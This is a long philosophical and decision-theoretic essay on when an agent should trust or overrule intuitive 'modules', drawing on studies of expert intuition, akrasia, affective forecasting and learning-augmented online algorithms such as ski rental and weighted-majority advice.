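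Other evidence suggests that people sometimes know more than they can say. Maia and McClelland themselves cite work in which people's explanations leave out what seems to have governed their choice, and work in which people perform a task better than their description of it would predict. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of the field, describes gut feeling as a kind of knowledge we act on but can't explain.

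*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in newborn intensive care who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests did, but at first couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and identified the signs they had used. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training programme.

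The nurses were aware that a baby looked ill, as Newell and Shanks could point out, but what matters for the agent is that they initially couldn't say which signs made it look ill. A process can count as a module without doing any hidden reasoning. Patiently questioning the nurses recovered much of what the process had been using, as it did with the card players.

### Heartbeats on a trading floor

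If the body provides useful warnings, people who sense it more accurately might make better decisions. Kandasamy, Garfinkel and colleagues tested this with 18 male hedge fund traders in *Interoceptive Ability Predicts Survival on a London Trading Floor* (2016). Each man silently counted his heartbeats over six short periods without taking his pulse, and the researchers compared his count with the true number. They also tested 48 men of similar age who were not traders.

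The traders scored 78.2 on average, and the other men scored 66.9. If a man's heart beat 40 times, he would get these scores by counting about 32 or 29 beats. Traders with higher scores also made more money and had been trading for longer. The five beginners, with up to four years' experience, averaged 68.7, and the eight traders with more than eight years' experience averaged 85.3. Kandasamy and colleagues suggest that traders with poor gut feelings tend to drop out.

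But Kandasamy and colleagues tested each trader only once and did not track any of them through to the end of their time in the job. They acknowledge that field work can't establish causes. Success might give traders more time to exercise, which could make them fitter and better at sensing their heartbeats. They think this is plausible but less likely, because heartbeat scores still predicted success after they accounted for measures such as heart rate and body mass.

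The analysis of profit also included only 16 traders. Their heartbeat scores correlated with profit at about 0.52, but by the usual approximation, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.81. A second test, in which traders judged whether a series of tones was in time with their heartbeat, did not predict profit or experience. *How Neurobiology Elucidates the Role of Emotions in Financial Decision-Making* calls the link between heartbeats and profit credible because it fits other research on the brain, but says that without that research it could have been a fluke.

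The counting test may also measure what a man knows as well as what he feels, since someone who knows that his heart usually beats 60 times a minute can score well by counting seconds. But Kandasamy and colleagues' data suggest that medical knowledge alone doesn't help much, since the 16 medical students in the comparison group averaged only 65.9.

Even if good traders sense their hearts better, the study doesn't show that they used their heartbeats to choose trades. The traders took the test at rest, and nobody compared their bodily feelings before good trades with those before bad ones. The stories about George Soros's back lacked that comparison too.

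### When experience makes a hunch reliable

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements are often wrong, and Gary Klein spent much of his studying experts whose intuitions are often right. When they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* together, they expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a similar consensus among researchers that decision-making expertise develops only under certain conditions.

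Kahneman and Klein adopt Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition. A cue in the situation reminds an expert of patterns stored in memory, and those patterns supply an answer. This produces skilled judgements only if the environment is regular enough to contain cues that indicate what will happen, and the person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

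A firefighting commander often meets both conditions. A burning building probably shows some signs before it collapses, and an experienced commander has seen many fires and soon found out what happened in each. Klein and his colleagues found that commanders usually thought of only one plan, imagined carrying it out, and adopted it if they saw no problem. However, such studies generally identify experts by their colleagues' opinions, which are weaker evidence of skill than a chess player's record of wins. A good commander's intuition may also fail in an unfamiliar fire, such as one in a skyscraper that has lost the heat shielding on its supports.

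Someone who picks shares to hold for years is in a much worse position. If public information could reliably show that a share was cheap, other investors would already have bought it and raised the price. The stock picker also waits years for each result and may mistake luck for skill. Even if he is good at judging whether a company's sales will grow, he may not be good at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Kahneman and Klein call being skilled at some of a job's tasks but not others *fractionated expertise*, and think it is typical of professionals.

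The London traders are an intermediate case. They held their positions for a few hours at most, and often for seconds, so they got much quicker feedback than a stock picker does. The dispute is over whether their markets contain patterns that a person can learn.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century doctor who often had hunches that particular patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which gave them the disease and made his hunches look accurate. A learned aversion, such as the buyer's dread of family firms, can go uncorrected because the buyer avoids the deals that might show it was wrong.

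A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt he could tell how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt as strongly as before that he understood each candidate. The London traders' confidence in their heartbeat counts was related to neither their accuracy nor their profits.

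Even when an intuition contains real information, it may be too inconsistent to make the best use of it. Kahneman and Klein describe a study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality test scores. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements to estimate how much weight they gave each score, then used it to diagnose new patients. The formula was nearly always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. It contained no information the clinician lacked, but it applied the same weights every time.

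The business buyer only partly meets the two conditions. She has talked to people all her life and often found out soon afterwards whether they were hiding something, so she may be good at noticing a seller's discomfort. She has had far less practice judging whether a business is sound, and it takes years to find out whether such a judgment was right.

Her record of past deals may also be too short to make up for this. Suppose she felt uneasy before three of five bad deals and one of five sound ones, which gives the 60 and 20 per cent used earlier. If her unease had nothing to do with whether a deal was bad and occurred before 40 per cent of all deals, she would still have about an 11 per cent chance of a record at least this impressive.

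## Does the agent know its own interests well enough to overrule advice?

Even a buyer with an excellent record of spotting bad deals may be wrong about whether owning a business would be good for her. In the calculations so far, she knew in advance that a sound business was worth 100 to her and an unsound one −150, and she was unsure only about which kind she was buying. Most arguments for overriding a module also depend on the agent being the better judge of what is good for her. If she isn't, she may reject good advice because it conflicts with a mistaken idea of what she needs.

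### Mill's defence

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of this assumption in *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that each person is "the person most interested in his own well-being". Other people care very little how her life goes unless they have a strong personal attachment to her. She also knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than any outsider can. A society that overrules her has to rely on general presumptions, which may be false, and which outsiders may misapply even when they are true.

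Mill was arguing against coercion. He allowed others to press even unwanted advice on an adult, as long as she made the final decision. He argued that the mistakes a person makes against advice do less harm than letting others force her to do what they think is good for her, but he didn't claim that people seldom mistake their own good.

The buyer's module, however, is part of her. The process behind her unease was at work in every meeting with the seller, and it may respond to feelings of hers that she hasn't noticed. If the case for trusting her depends on how close she is to her own life, it supports trusting her unease roughly as much as her deliberate judgement. Mill's reason for her to trust herself over her neighbours therefore doesn't favour one part of her over another.

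His point about general presumptions counts against some modules. The buyer's dread of family firms comes from one failure but extends to every family firm, whatever this one's accounts show. But deliberate judgements can have the same fault. Someone who believes that people should always finish a degree is also applying a general presumption, and it may not fit her case.

### Reading welfare off choice

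Economists find out what is good for a person more simply, by looking at what she chooses. If she takes tea when she could have had coffee for the same price, they infer that she prefers tea, and when they assess a policy they usually count her as better off with tea. This method doesn't require anyone to observe her thoughts or feelings. It also allows for differences in taste and gives no official the power to decide what she ought to want.

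But it can't help the buyer decide on the evening before she signs. Whether she overrides her unease and signs or follows it and walks away, her choice will count as the better one for her, so she needs a standard that her choice could fail to meet.

R. M. Hare connected choice and judgement just as closely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) explains that, on his view, a person who is able to do something now and doesn't do it can't sincerely judge that she ought to. What looks like akrasia must then be either a compulsion or lip service to other people's standards. The encyclopedia cites a counterexample from J. L. Austin, in which a diner takes two portions of ice cream when there is only one for each person. He gives in to temptation calmly, without losing control of himself. The encyclopedia also uses Michael Bratman's example of Sam against Davidson's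 account of akrasia, and the example is a problem for Hare too. Sam is deep into a bottle of wine, although he has to get up early the next day with a clear head. He tells a friend that it would be best to abstain and that he is drinking anyway. If choices settled what is good for people, the wine would be good for Sam, but Sam himself doesn't believe that it is.

An economist can reply that choices are only evidence of welfare, and weak evidence when people make mistakes. On that view, the buyer's ranking of her options is one piece of evidence about her interests, and the module's recommendation is another.

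### The student who was right to quit

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that a feeling can be better evidence than a considered judgement. Her example is Emily, who has always thought it best to take a doctorate in chemistry. As the programme goes on, Emily becomes restless, sad and unmotivated. Each time she reconsiders her plans, she discounts these feelings and concludes that she should carry on. But she has good reasons to leave, since her talents don't suit a career in chemistry and she is very different from the students who thrive in the programme. One day she quits on impulse, still believing that she ought to stay. As *acting rationally* (2019) retells the story, she works out what was wrong only years later, when she has settled into another job.

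Emily's dissatisfaction came from a module that responded to how badly the programme suited her, a fact her deliberation left out. Arpaly concludes that Emily was more rational to quit than she would have been to stay. In a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, Arpaly writes that a person's best judgement "is just another belief". Quitting conflicts with Emily's best judgement, that she should stay, but fits many more of her beliefs and desires.

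*Rational Akrasia* (2009), a blog post defending Arpaly, gives a more extreme case in its comments. In a bout of depression, a new mother judges that her baby will ruin her life and that she ought to abandon it, but she can't bring herself to do so. All her friends can see that she is very attached to the child, who will bring her great joy, and they will be relieved that she didn't act on her judgement. One commenter objected that it must be rational to act on one's best guess, even if the guess turns out to be wrong. *Rational Akrasia* replies that the mother has misread the evidence she already had, including the evidence of her own attachment, and so hasn't just been unlucky with the facts.

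Arpaly argues that Emily wasn't merely lucky, even though she couldn't have said why she was leaving, because people often act for reasons without deliberating. A tennis player who returns a fast serve brilliantly has no time to weigh her options, but nobody puts the shot down to luck. Arpaly also describes a second Emily, who takes in the signs of a bad fit over three years without ever including them in her deliberations. At the end of the third year, it dawns on her that she should leave.

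With some invented numbers, we can show how evidence could build up in this way. Suppose Emily starts with a credence of 0.8 that the programme suits her. A year of steady unhappiness happens to 25 per cent of students whom the programme suits and 70 per cent of those whom it doesn't. After one such year, her credence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.25) / (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.59,

and after a second it should fall to about 0.34. If she discounts her feelings, it stays at 0.8. The second year probably tells her less than this, because someone with a gloomy temperament would be unhappy in both years whatever she studied. But Emily made her mistake before she quit, by leaving her unhappiness out of the evidence.

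### Feelings that notice and feelings that don't

Karen Jones, in *Emotion, Weakness of Will, and the Normative Conception of Agency* (2003), holds that emotions sometimes alert us to important reasons we can't put into words, even when we have judged, on good grounds, that no such reasons exist. Emily's sadness is a natural example.

Other feelings persist against a person's judgement and are wrong. *How is recalcitrant emotion possible?* (2013) describes Jane, who was bitten by a dog as a child and is still afraid of dogs, including Fido, a puppy she knows to be harmless. The article compares her fear to an akratic act (one done against one's better judgement), in that both respond to reasons, but inferior ones.

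Neither Emily nor Jane can argue herself out of her feeling, so a feeling's persistence doesn't show that it is right. Jane would be afraid of Fido however gentle he was, whereas Emily's sadness would presumably have lifted if the work had suited her. Emily also had years of daily experience of how the work felt, the kind of regular feedback that expert intuition needs.

### Advice that nobody can follow

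Arpaly explicitly says that she is not advising anyone to act against their best judgement. She distinguishes an account of rationality, which describes when people act rationally, from an instruction manual for deciding what to do. An account can include the verdict that Emily was more rational to quit, but a manual can't include the instruction to act against her best judgement, because if she accepted it, she would then judge it best to quit, and quitting would no longer go against her judgement.

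An agent deciding whether to overrule a module therefore can't apply Arpaly's conclusion directly. While Emily was deciding, she could only ask how much weight her feeling deserved, because she didn't yet know that it was the better guide.

Many philosophers think something is wrong with Emily's conduct even if it turned out well. Donald Davidson held that a rational person does what she judges best in light of all the relevant reasons available to her, so an akratic person is irrational by her own standards. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary of the traditional view, someone who acts against her own conclusion about the balance of reasons is not reasoning well, however good the result.

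Hinchman (2012), in *Rational requirements and 'rational' akrasia*, agrees that akrasia is always incoherent but thinks Arpaly and Jones have noticed something important. If you judge that you ought to do something and find that you don't intend to do it, rationality on one reading requires you to form the intention. On the reading Hinchman prefers, it requires only that you not hold the judgement without the intention, so you can either form the intention or give up the judgement.

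Hinchman gives the example of someone who decides to buy a stock, reaches for the phone and pulls back. This may be cowardice, or it may be a sign that they aren't a good judge of the matter, at least today. They are briefly incoherent, because they still think they should call. If the doubt then leads them to reconsider and drop that conclusion, Hinchman counts the whole process as reasoning, even if they found no new fact about the stock.

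Hinchman gives Jones the same answer. She holds that a feeling can rationally guide a person against her own judgement, provided the person is committed to monitoring herself and would distrust the judgement if she were monitoring properly. He replies that someone with this commitment must also reconsider the judgement, not just follow the feeling.

When Emily couldn't make herself go to the laboratory, she could have followed this advice and asked whether her conclusion about the doctorate deserved her trust, instead of asking only how to try harder. But the advice doesn't tell her the answer. Hinchman says that it is irrational for her to remain incoherent, but that rationality doesn't determine whether she should follow her judgement or abandon it.

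Coherence also doesn't ensure that she gets her interests right. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn thinks he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but can't bring himself to do it. Hinchman imagines a reversed Huck who judges that he ought to help Jim, but gives up this judgement because he can't bring himself to break the law. The reversed Huck might be reasoning admirably from his own point of view, but he ends up further from what he has reason to do. An agent who drops a sound judgement because of a fear like Jane's could make the same mistake while remaining coherent.

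### Predicting how it will feel

The business buyer has to predict how she will feel about a life she hasn't tried, whereas Emily was already unhappy. Psychologists call this kind of prediction affective forecasting, and Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson made its errors famous. In many studies, people overestimated how strongly and for how long future events would affect them, a tendency known as the *impact bias*. *Using emotion to guide decisions* notes that people overestimate how long they will suffer after a break-up, how happy a higher income will make them and how much they will enjoy their holidays. They picture the sunset over the beach but not the sunburn, and they get used to things faster than they expect.

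Researchers disagree about how large these errors are. In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) accepted that people may overestimate how long their feelings will last, but argued that they misjudge the initial intensity less than earlier research had suggested. They attributed much of the apparent error to a mismatch between the questions people were asked before and after an event. Suppose a voter predicts how she will feel if her candidate loses, and after the defeat a researcher asks how she feels in general. She was thinking about the election when she made the prediction, but now she is also thinking about other things, such as work, so her answer may differ from her prediction even if she correctly predicted her feelings about the defeat. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* describes this flaw as common to most questionnaires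 in the field.

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that Levine and colleagues had left out many studies that contradicted their claim, classified studies badly, miscoded some, and merged conditions designed to have opposite effects. The dispute has continued. *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* still treats the bias as robust while acknowledging problems with the methods behind it. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* calls the general claim of overestimation "too simple", because some studies find accurate forecasts or underestimates. It also reports that about two thirds of the articles in two large reviews focused on inaccuracy, with words such as "error", "bias" and "failure" in their titles. Researchers who look for errors may neglect accurate forecasts.

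Many of these studies concern unusual events, but *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026) examines how well people predict their feelings a day or a week ahead. The studies of unusual events may be more relevant to the buyer, because few people buy a business more than once or twice.

### When a wrong forecast changes the choice

An agent can greatly misjudge how she will feel and still choose correctly. After the buyer felt uneasy, her credence that the business was sound was about 0.44, and signing had an expected utility of about −41. Suppose the 100 and the 150 measure the happiness and misery she expects, and both are twice what she would actually feel. With the true figures of 50 and 75, signing has an expected utility of about −20, so she should still walk away.

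But suppose she overestimates only how miserable failure would make her. A sound business would be worth 100, as she thinks, but a failed one would be worth −75 because she would recover sooner than she expects. Signing is then worth about 1.6, so she should sign. If her module's warning reflects the same exaggerated fear of failure, her judgement and her unease will both be wrong, even though they agree.

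Forecasts can also lead to a wrong choice when a person gets used to one option faster than another. Suppose a man can rent a flat with a beautiful view or one close to his work. He expects the view to be worth 10 a week to him and the short journey 6. Over a year, he predicts 520 from the view and 312 from the journey, so he chooses the view. If the view is worth only 2 a week to him after the first eight weeks, he will get 80 + 88 = 168 from it. If the short journey keeps its value, he should have chosen the flat close to his work.

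According to *Do We Know What We Enjoy?*, people are generally good at predicting whether an experience will be pleasant or unpleasant, but worse at predicting how intense the feeling will be or how long it will last. If so, an agent should be better at choosing between a good option and a bad one than between two good ones. She may have more reason to consider a module's advice when it disagrees with her about which of two pleasant flats to rent than when it recommends a flat she is sure she would hate.

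The philosopher Daniel Haybron argues that people can also be ignorant of how they feel now. In one of his examples, someone who lives with a noisy refrigerator stops noticing the noise, and realises only when the motor cuts out that she has a headache and that the sound had been bothering her. A low mood or constant tension may escape notice in the same way. If Haybron is right, Emily might have told a friend that she was content while her difficulty getting out of bed showed otherwise, so her report of her own happiness would be fallible too.

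### Is there a true preference to find?

Behavioural economists study how people's choices depart from the standard model of rationality. Since a choice may not reflect a person's welfare, they often judge her welfare by what she would choose if she were fully informed and attentive, reasoned without error, and had complete self-control. On this approach, the buyer's true preference is the one she would have without her mistakes, and a good module would help her act on it.

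The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object that this puts a perfectly rational agent inside each person, surrounded by a faulty psychology that distorts what it wants. They see no psychological reason to think such an agent exists. A diner might choose cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. She may know exactly what is in both and have made no mistake in reasoning, but find whichever she sees first more appealing. Correcting errors would then not reveal which she really prefers.

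The buyer may be in the same position. She wants the business when she reads the accounts at her desk, but wants to keep her savings and weekends when she lies awake at night. If neither wish comes from a mistake, she can't justify overruling her unease by saying that it conflicts with what she truly wants. But she can't say that the module represents her true preferences either.

One reply is that we can correct particular errors without assuming that the agent has a complete and consistent set of underlying preferences. If the buyer has misread £40,000 of debt as £4,000, she is wrong about the business whichever of her moods reflects what she really wants.

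Another reply is that interests need not be preferences. Bankruptcy or a serious illness would be bad for the buyer in either mood. But this only covers outcomes the buyer would consider bad in both moods, so it doesn't settle how much money a free weekend is worth.

A person may also have to construct an overall preference instead of discovering one. In *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia*, Sebo imagines someone who puts career slightly ahead of family at work and family slightly ahead of career at home. At home, this person wants to leave for work at ten. Leaving at nine is a fair compromise between the two sides, and it can be useful to think of it as what "I" prefer. Sebo compares this overall self to a centre of gravity, a simplified summary of many changing traits that helps a person explain and plan her behaviour.

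On this account, the person as a whole has views that matter, although no inner agent holds them. Sebo thinks it can be rational to act for "part of me" against "me", for example when the part in control has good reason to think another part is a poor judge of the question. But he adds that the parts generally have strong reasons to keep the compromise, because each wants things it can get only with the others' cooperation. The buyer can therefore treat a module's demand as one claim among several. If she gives in to the fear of losing her weekends whenever it arises, she has abandoned the compromise.

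### What a fully informed self would advise

Some philosophers define a person's good without relying on her actual preferences. On an *ideal-adviser* account, your good is whatever a fully informed and perfectly rational version of you would want for you. Baker's *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect* discusses Michael Smith's related theory of reasons, on which you have most reason to do what such a counterpart would do in your place or advise you to do. Peter Railton has used a similar idea to explain a person's good.

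It matters that the ideal self gives advice instead of acting. A fully informed buyer would not need to phone the supplier, since she would already know what he would say, but she might well advise the actual buyer to phone him.

These accounts explain how a person can be wrong about her own interests. Emily's ideal adviser would have known about her talents and told her to leave. On these accounts, the agent's judgement and the module's recommendation are both estimates of what the adviser would say. Neither is right by definition, but the one that draws on more of the relevant facts is more likely to be right, provided both answer the same question.

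David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised a difficulty about full information. As Baker summarises it, a fully informed person could not know what it is like to be surprised or to have a new experience, so she would not be fully informed after all. The same difficulty arises if the buyer's adviser must know from experience what both possible lives are like. Part of what it is like to spend thirty years in one job may be never having done anything else, and an adviser who has also run a business can't have that experience. She might forget the first life before starting the second, but she would have to remember both to compare them, and the order in which the memories returned might affect her verdict.

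Rosati also objected that a fully informed version of a person might be too different from her for its preferences to matter. Someone who has lived a thousand lives might find a small stationery business unbearably dull, but that would be weak evidence about whether the buyer would enjoy it. David Enoch has asked what reason we have to choose full information as the standard, other than that it gives the answers we already expect.

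Baker adds his own argument that no one could both know everything and reason perfectly about what to do. An omniscient person would already know everything she was going to do, and not because she had decided to do it. If she was certain in this way that she would sign, deliberating about whether to sign would be pointless. Baker aims this argument at theories that explain all reasons for action in terms of such a person. He leaves open whether it also defeats accounts limited to a person's own good.

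A more modest version avoids most of these problems. The buyer can ask what she would choose if she knew a few more relevant facts, such as why the seller hesitated and how she would feel about the work after six months. This better-informed version of the buyer is close enough to her for its preferences to matter. But the buyer can't consult that version of herself, and a module that knows one of those facts is not the same thing. It might know why the seller hesitated and still recommend whatever best protects the buyer from embarrassment.

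### When two rankings disagree

These objections suggest that an agent is right about her own good less often than she supposes, though they don't show that she is hopeless at judging it. We can work out how this affects what she should do in a simple case.

Suppose an agent faces many choices between two options. In each choice, one option is better for her, either is equally likely to be the better one, and the same amount is at stake. She picks the better option 60 per cent of the time, her module does so 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. We used these percentages earlier for questions of fact, and the arithmetic is the same for questions about her interests. Out of every 100 choices, the module alone is right on 32 and the agent alone on 12. If she overrides the module whenever they disagree, because she is the authority on her own interests, she will be wrong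 in about 73 per cent of those disagreements.

Now suppose that the module sometimes serves ends that have nothing to do with her good. With chance *q*, its ranking is mere noise from her point of view and is right only half of the time. Its overall accuracy is then

0.8(1 − *q*) + 0.5*q* = 0.8 − 0.3*q*,

which equals her own accuracy of 0.6 when *q* is two thirds.

| Chance that the module's ranking is noise | Module's overall accuracy | Chance that the module is right when they disagree |
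|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 73% |
| 1/3 | 70% | 61% |
| 2/3 | 60% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 40% |

So she should override the module only if *q* is above two thirds. Even if the module serves other ends more often than not, following it when they disagree can still be the better choice. She can reach this result by comparing two accuracies, without trusting the module completely.

The threshold applies to her estimate of *q* before she hears the recommendation. A noisy ranking disagrees with hers 50 per cent of the time and an informed one 44 per cent, so disagreement is slight evidence of noise. If she estimates *q* after learning that the rankings disagree, the threshold is 25/36, or about 0.69.

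The comparison holds even if the agent's and the module's errors are correlated, because the share of cases in which only the module is right always exceeds the share in which only the agent is right by the difference in their accuracies. If they share many errors, perhaps because both exaggerate the misery of failure, they will disagree less often, but the module will be right in a larger share of their disagreements.

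Unequal stakes can reverse the result, even if the module's ranking is never noise. If each of the 12 choices that only the agent gets right matters three times as much as each of the 32 that only the module gets right, she does better to override it in every disagreement. Her 12 choices then have a total weight of 36, compared with 32 for the module's.

She also has to be more careful if the module's other ends are opposed to her good and not merely unrelated to it. Suppose there is a chance *q* that it ranks the options for an opposite end, in which case it gets her interests right only 20 per cent of the time. Its overall accuracy is then 0.8 − 0.6*q*, and she should override it once *q* is above one third. If *q* is above two thirds, its accuracy is below 40 per cent, so when it endorses the option she favours, that option is probably wrong and she should choose the other one.

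All of these thresholds depend on how well she knows her own interests. Suppose *q* is 0.3 and the module's other ends are merely unrelated to hers, so that it is right 71 per cent of the time. An agent who is right 60 per cent of the time but believes she is right 75 per cent of the time will think she should override the module whenever *q* is above one sixth. She will therefore override it in every disagreement and be right 60 per cent of the time, when she could have been right 71 per cent of the time by following it.

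## How can an agent use advice it cannot check?

In the last section, the agent had to estimate how often the module's ranking was noise. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* requires even more of her, namely beliefs about the adviser's accuracy, values and reach. She may have no basis for any of these. Computer scientists have designed rules for this case that limit how much she can lose from bad advice, whether the module is mistaken, has other aims or is working against her.

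Many of these rules are *online algorithms*, procedures that must act before all the relevant facts are known. Two measures describe how well such a rule uses advice. *Consistency* is how well the rule guarantees the agent will do when the advice is right, and *robustness* is how well it guarantees she will do however wrong the advice is. Both compare her cost with the lowest cost she could have achieved with hindsight. A ratio of 1 is perfect, and a ratio of 3 means that her cost may be three times that minimum.

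### Renting or buying skis

The standard example is a skier who can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $10, and doesn't know how long her season will last. If she knew, she should rent for a season shorter than ten days and otherwise buy on the first day.

Without advice, she should rent for nine days and buy on the tenth. She pays the minimum if the season ends before she buys, and otherwise pays 9 + 10 = 19, which is 1.9 times the minimum. No other fixed buying day has a better guarantee. If she buys on day 5 and the season ends that evening, she has paid 14 when 5 would have been enough. If she waits until after day 10, a long season costs her more than 19.

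Suppose she has a hunch about how many days she will ski. If she trusts it completely, she buys skis on the first day if she expects to ski at least ten days, and never buys them if she expects fewer. She spends as little as possible if the hunch is right. But if she expects a short season and skis for 200 days, she pays 200 instead of 10.

*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024, a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper) gives a rule between these extremes. The skier chooses a number *λ* between 0 and 1, with a smaller *λ* meaning more trust in the hunch. If skis cost *b*, she buys on day *λb* when the hunch predicts a long season and on day *b*/*λ* when it predicts a short one, rounding up to a whole day. She pays at most 1 + *λ* times the minimum if the hunch is right and at most 1 + 1/*λ* times if it is wrong.

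With *λ* at 0.5 and a price of 10, the buying days are 5 and 20. The guarantees are 1.5 and 3, and the exact ratios at this price are slightly better.

| Rule | Hunch | Buys on | Worst ratio if the hunch is right | Worst ratio if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the hunch | Either | Day 10 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Trust it completely | Long season | Day 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Trust it completely | Short season | Never | 1 | No limit |
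| *λ* = 0.5 | Long season | Day 5 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| *λ* = 0.5 | Short season | Day 20 | 1 | 2.9 |

Small errors do less damage than large ones. Kumar and colleagues also prove that if the hunch is wrong by *η* days, the ratio is at most 1 + *λ* + *η*/((1 − *λ*) × the minimum cost). If the hunch predicts ten days and the season lasts nine, the ratio is at most about 1.72. She actually pays 14 instead of 9, a ratio of about 1.56.

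*Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, a survey of the field by Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), emphasises that the skier has to choose *λ* before she finds out how good the hunch is. If she sets it to 0.2, she buys on day 2 after a long-season hunch, and her worst ratio is 1.1 if the hunch is right and 5.5 if it is wrong. The guarantees don't depend on what she believes about the module, but she still has to decide how much risk to take on it.

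### A better rule for the skier

One buying day in the table is later than it needs to be. Li, Christianson and Li (2025) point out in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* that when the hunch predicts a short season, the skier should buy on day 10 instead of day 20. If the hunch is right, the season ends before either day and she pays the minimum. If it is wrong, she pays at most 1.9 times the minimum instead of 2.9 times.

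The exact prediction can matter too. If the hunch is that the season will last 11 days, she can rent for all 11 and buy on day 12 if the season is still going. Her worst ratio is 1.1 if the hunch is right and 2.1 if it is wrong, both better than if she bought on day 5.

These improvements help only with some predictions. Li and colleagues report a proof by Wei and Zhang that, when skis are very expensive relative to the rent, no rule that fixes a buying day for each prediction can beat 1 + *λ* when the prediction is right without doing worse than 1 + 1/*λ* when it is wrong. The skier can get a better trade-off on average by choosing her buying day at random from a suitable distribution. For expensive skis and *λ* = 0.5, Kumar and colleagues' formulas then give about 1.27 if the prediction is right and 2.54 if it is wrong. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026)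 proves that a trade-off remains even if the prediction gives a probability for every possible length of season. A rule that does very well when those probabilities are right must risk a much larger loss when they are wrong.

These guarantees all concern ratios, but the skier may care instead about how much money she overspends. If she plans to buy on any day from 1 to 10, she can overspend by at most 9, which happens if the season ends on the day she buys. Buying on day 1 gives a terrible ratio if the season lasts one day, but she still overspends by only 9. By that measure, the worst case gives her no reason to delay buying when she has a hunch that the season will be long. It does give her a strong reason not to fully trust a hunch that the season will be short, because if she keeps renting with no set day to buy, her loss has no limit.

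### Learning whom to follow

The skier makes only one purchase, so she can't learn how good her hunches are. An agent who gets advice on many questions can compare the module's track record with her own and weight their judgements accordingly.

The *weighted-majority* algorithm, which *Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice* credits to Littlestone and Warmuth (1994), lets an agent use advice she cannot check from any number of advisers. Each adviser starts with a weight of 1. For each yes-or-no question, the agent adds up the weights of the advisers who gave each answer and picks the answer with the larger total. When she learns the correct answer, she multiplies the weight of every adviser who was wrong by the same factor, such as 0.9.

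An agent with two advisers can follow whichever has made fewer mistakes, but an opponent who can predict her choices can exploit this rule. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) describes a case in which one adviser always answers A, another always answers B, and an opponent always makes the agent's choice the wrong one. After 1,000 questions, the agent has made 1,000 mistakes, but one of the advisers has made at most 500.

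She can avoid this by choosing an adviser at random, with probability proportional to its weight. A version called Hedge also handles losses of different sizes. After each round, it multiplies each adviser's weight by *e*^(−*ηℓ*), where *ℓ* is the loss that the advice led to or would have led to, and *η* sets how quickly the weights change.

Her *regret* is her total loss minus the total loss of the better adviser in hindsight. *MetaCURL* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning, restates the standard bound for losses between 0 and 1. With *N* advisers and *T* rounds, and the best choice of *η*, regret is at most

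√((*T*/2) ln *N*).

For two advisers and 1,000 rounds, this is √(500 × 0.693), or about 19. Suppose the module makes 200 mistakes and the agent's own judgement makes 400. She can expect to make at most about 219 mistakes, even though she starts with no idea which is better. The best *η* is about 0.074, so each mistake lowers an adviser's weight by about 7 per cent. If after 100 rounds the module has made 20 mistakes and her own judgement has made 40, she follows the module about 82 per cent of the time.

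That value of *η* depends on the number of rounds. If she doesn't know how many there will be, she can lower *η* as she goes. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) proves a bound of √(*T* ln *N*) for this version, or about 26 in the example.

The guarantee is worth little to someone with a short record. Over 1,000 rounds the bound is less than 0.02 per round, but over ten rounds it is nearly 0.19. A person who buys ten businesses in her life could make almost two more bad choices than the better adviser and still be within the bound. The guarantee also only compares her with her advisers, so if they are both terrible, she may be too. Zhao and colleagues similarly point out that low regret against a group of advisers can make an agent robust only if at least one of them is safe.

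### Reversing bad advice

A module that is wrong on 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions is as useful as one that is right on 80 per cent, because the agent can reverse its answers. A module that is reliably wrong must have some information about the answer, while one that is right half of the time may be useless.

The agent can add a third adviser to her list, "the opposite of the module", and weight it by its record like the others, so she doesn't need to know in advance that the module is wrong. With three advisers, the bound over 1,000 rounds rises from about 19 to about 23. If the module makes 800 mistakes, its opposite makes 200, and she can expect to make at most about 223.

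Reversal is much less useful when there are more than two options. If the module always picks a bad company out of ten, she can rule out its choice but still has nine left.

Reversing the module's answers also fails if the module can predict that she will do so. Suppose the module knows the right answers and gives whichever answer will lead the agent to choose wrongly. It can start with wrong answers, then switch to right ones once she learns to reverse them. This works whenever her response is predictable. She can try to be unpredictable by following each answer with probability *p* and reversing it otherwise. The module will then give wrong answers if *p* is above one half and right answers if *p* is below one half, so she is right at most half of the time, which is no better than ignoring the module and tossing a coin.

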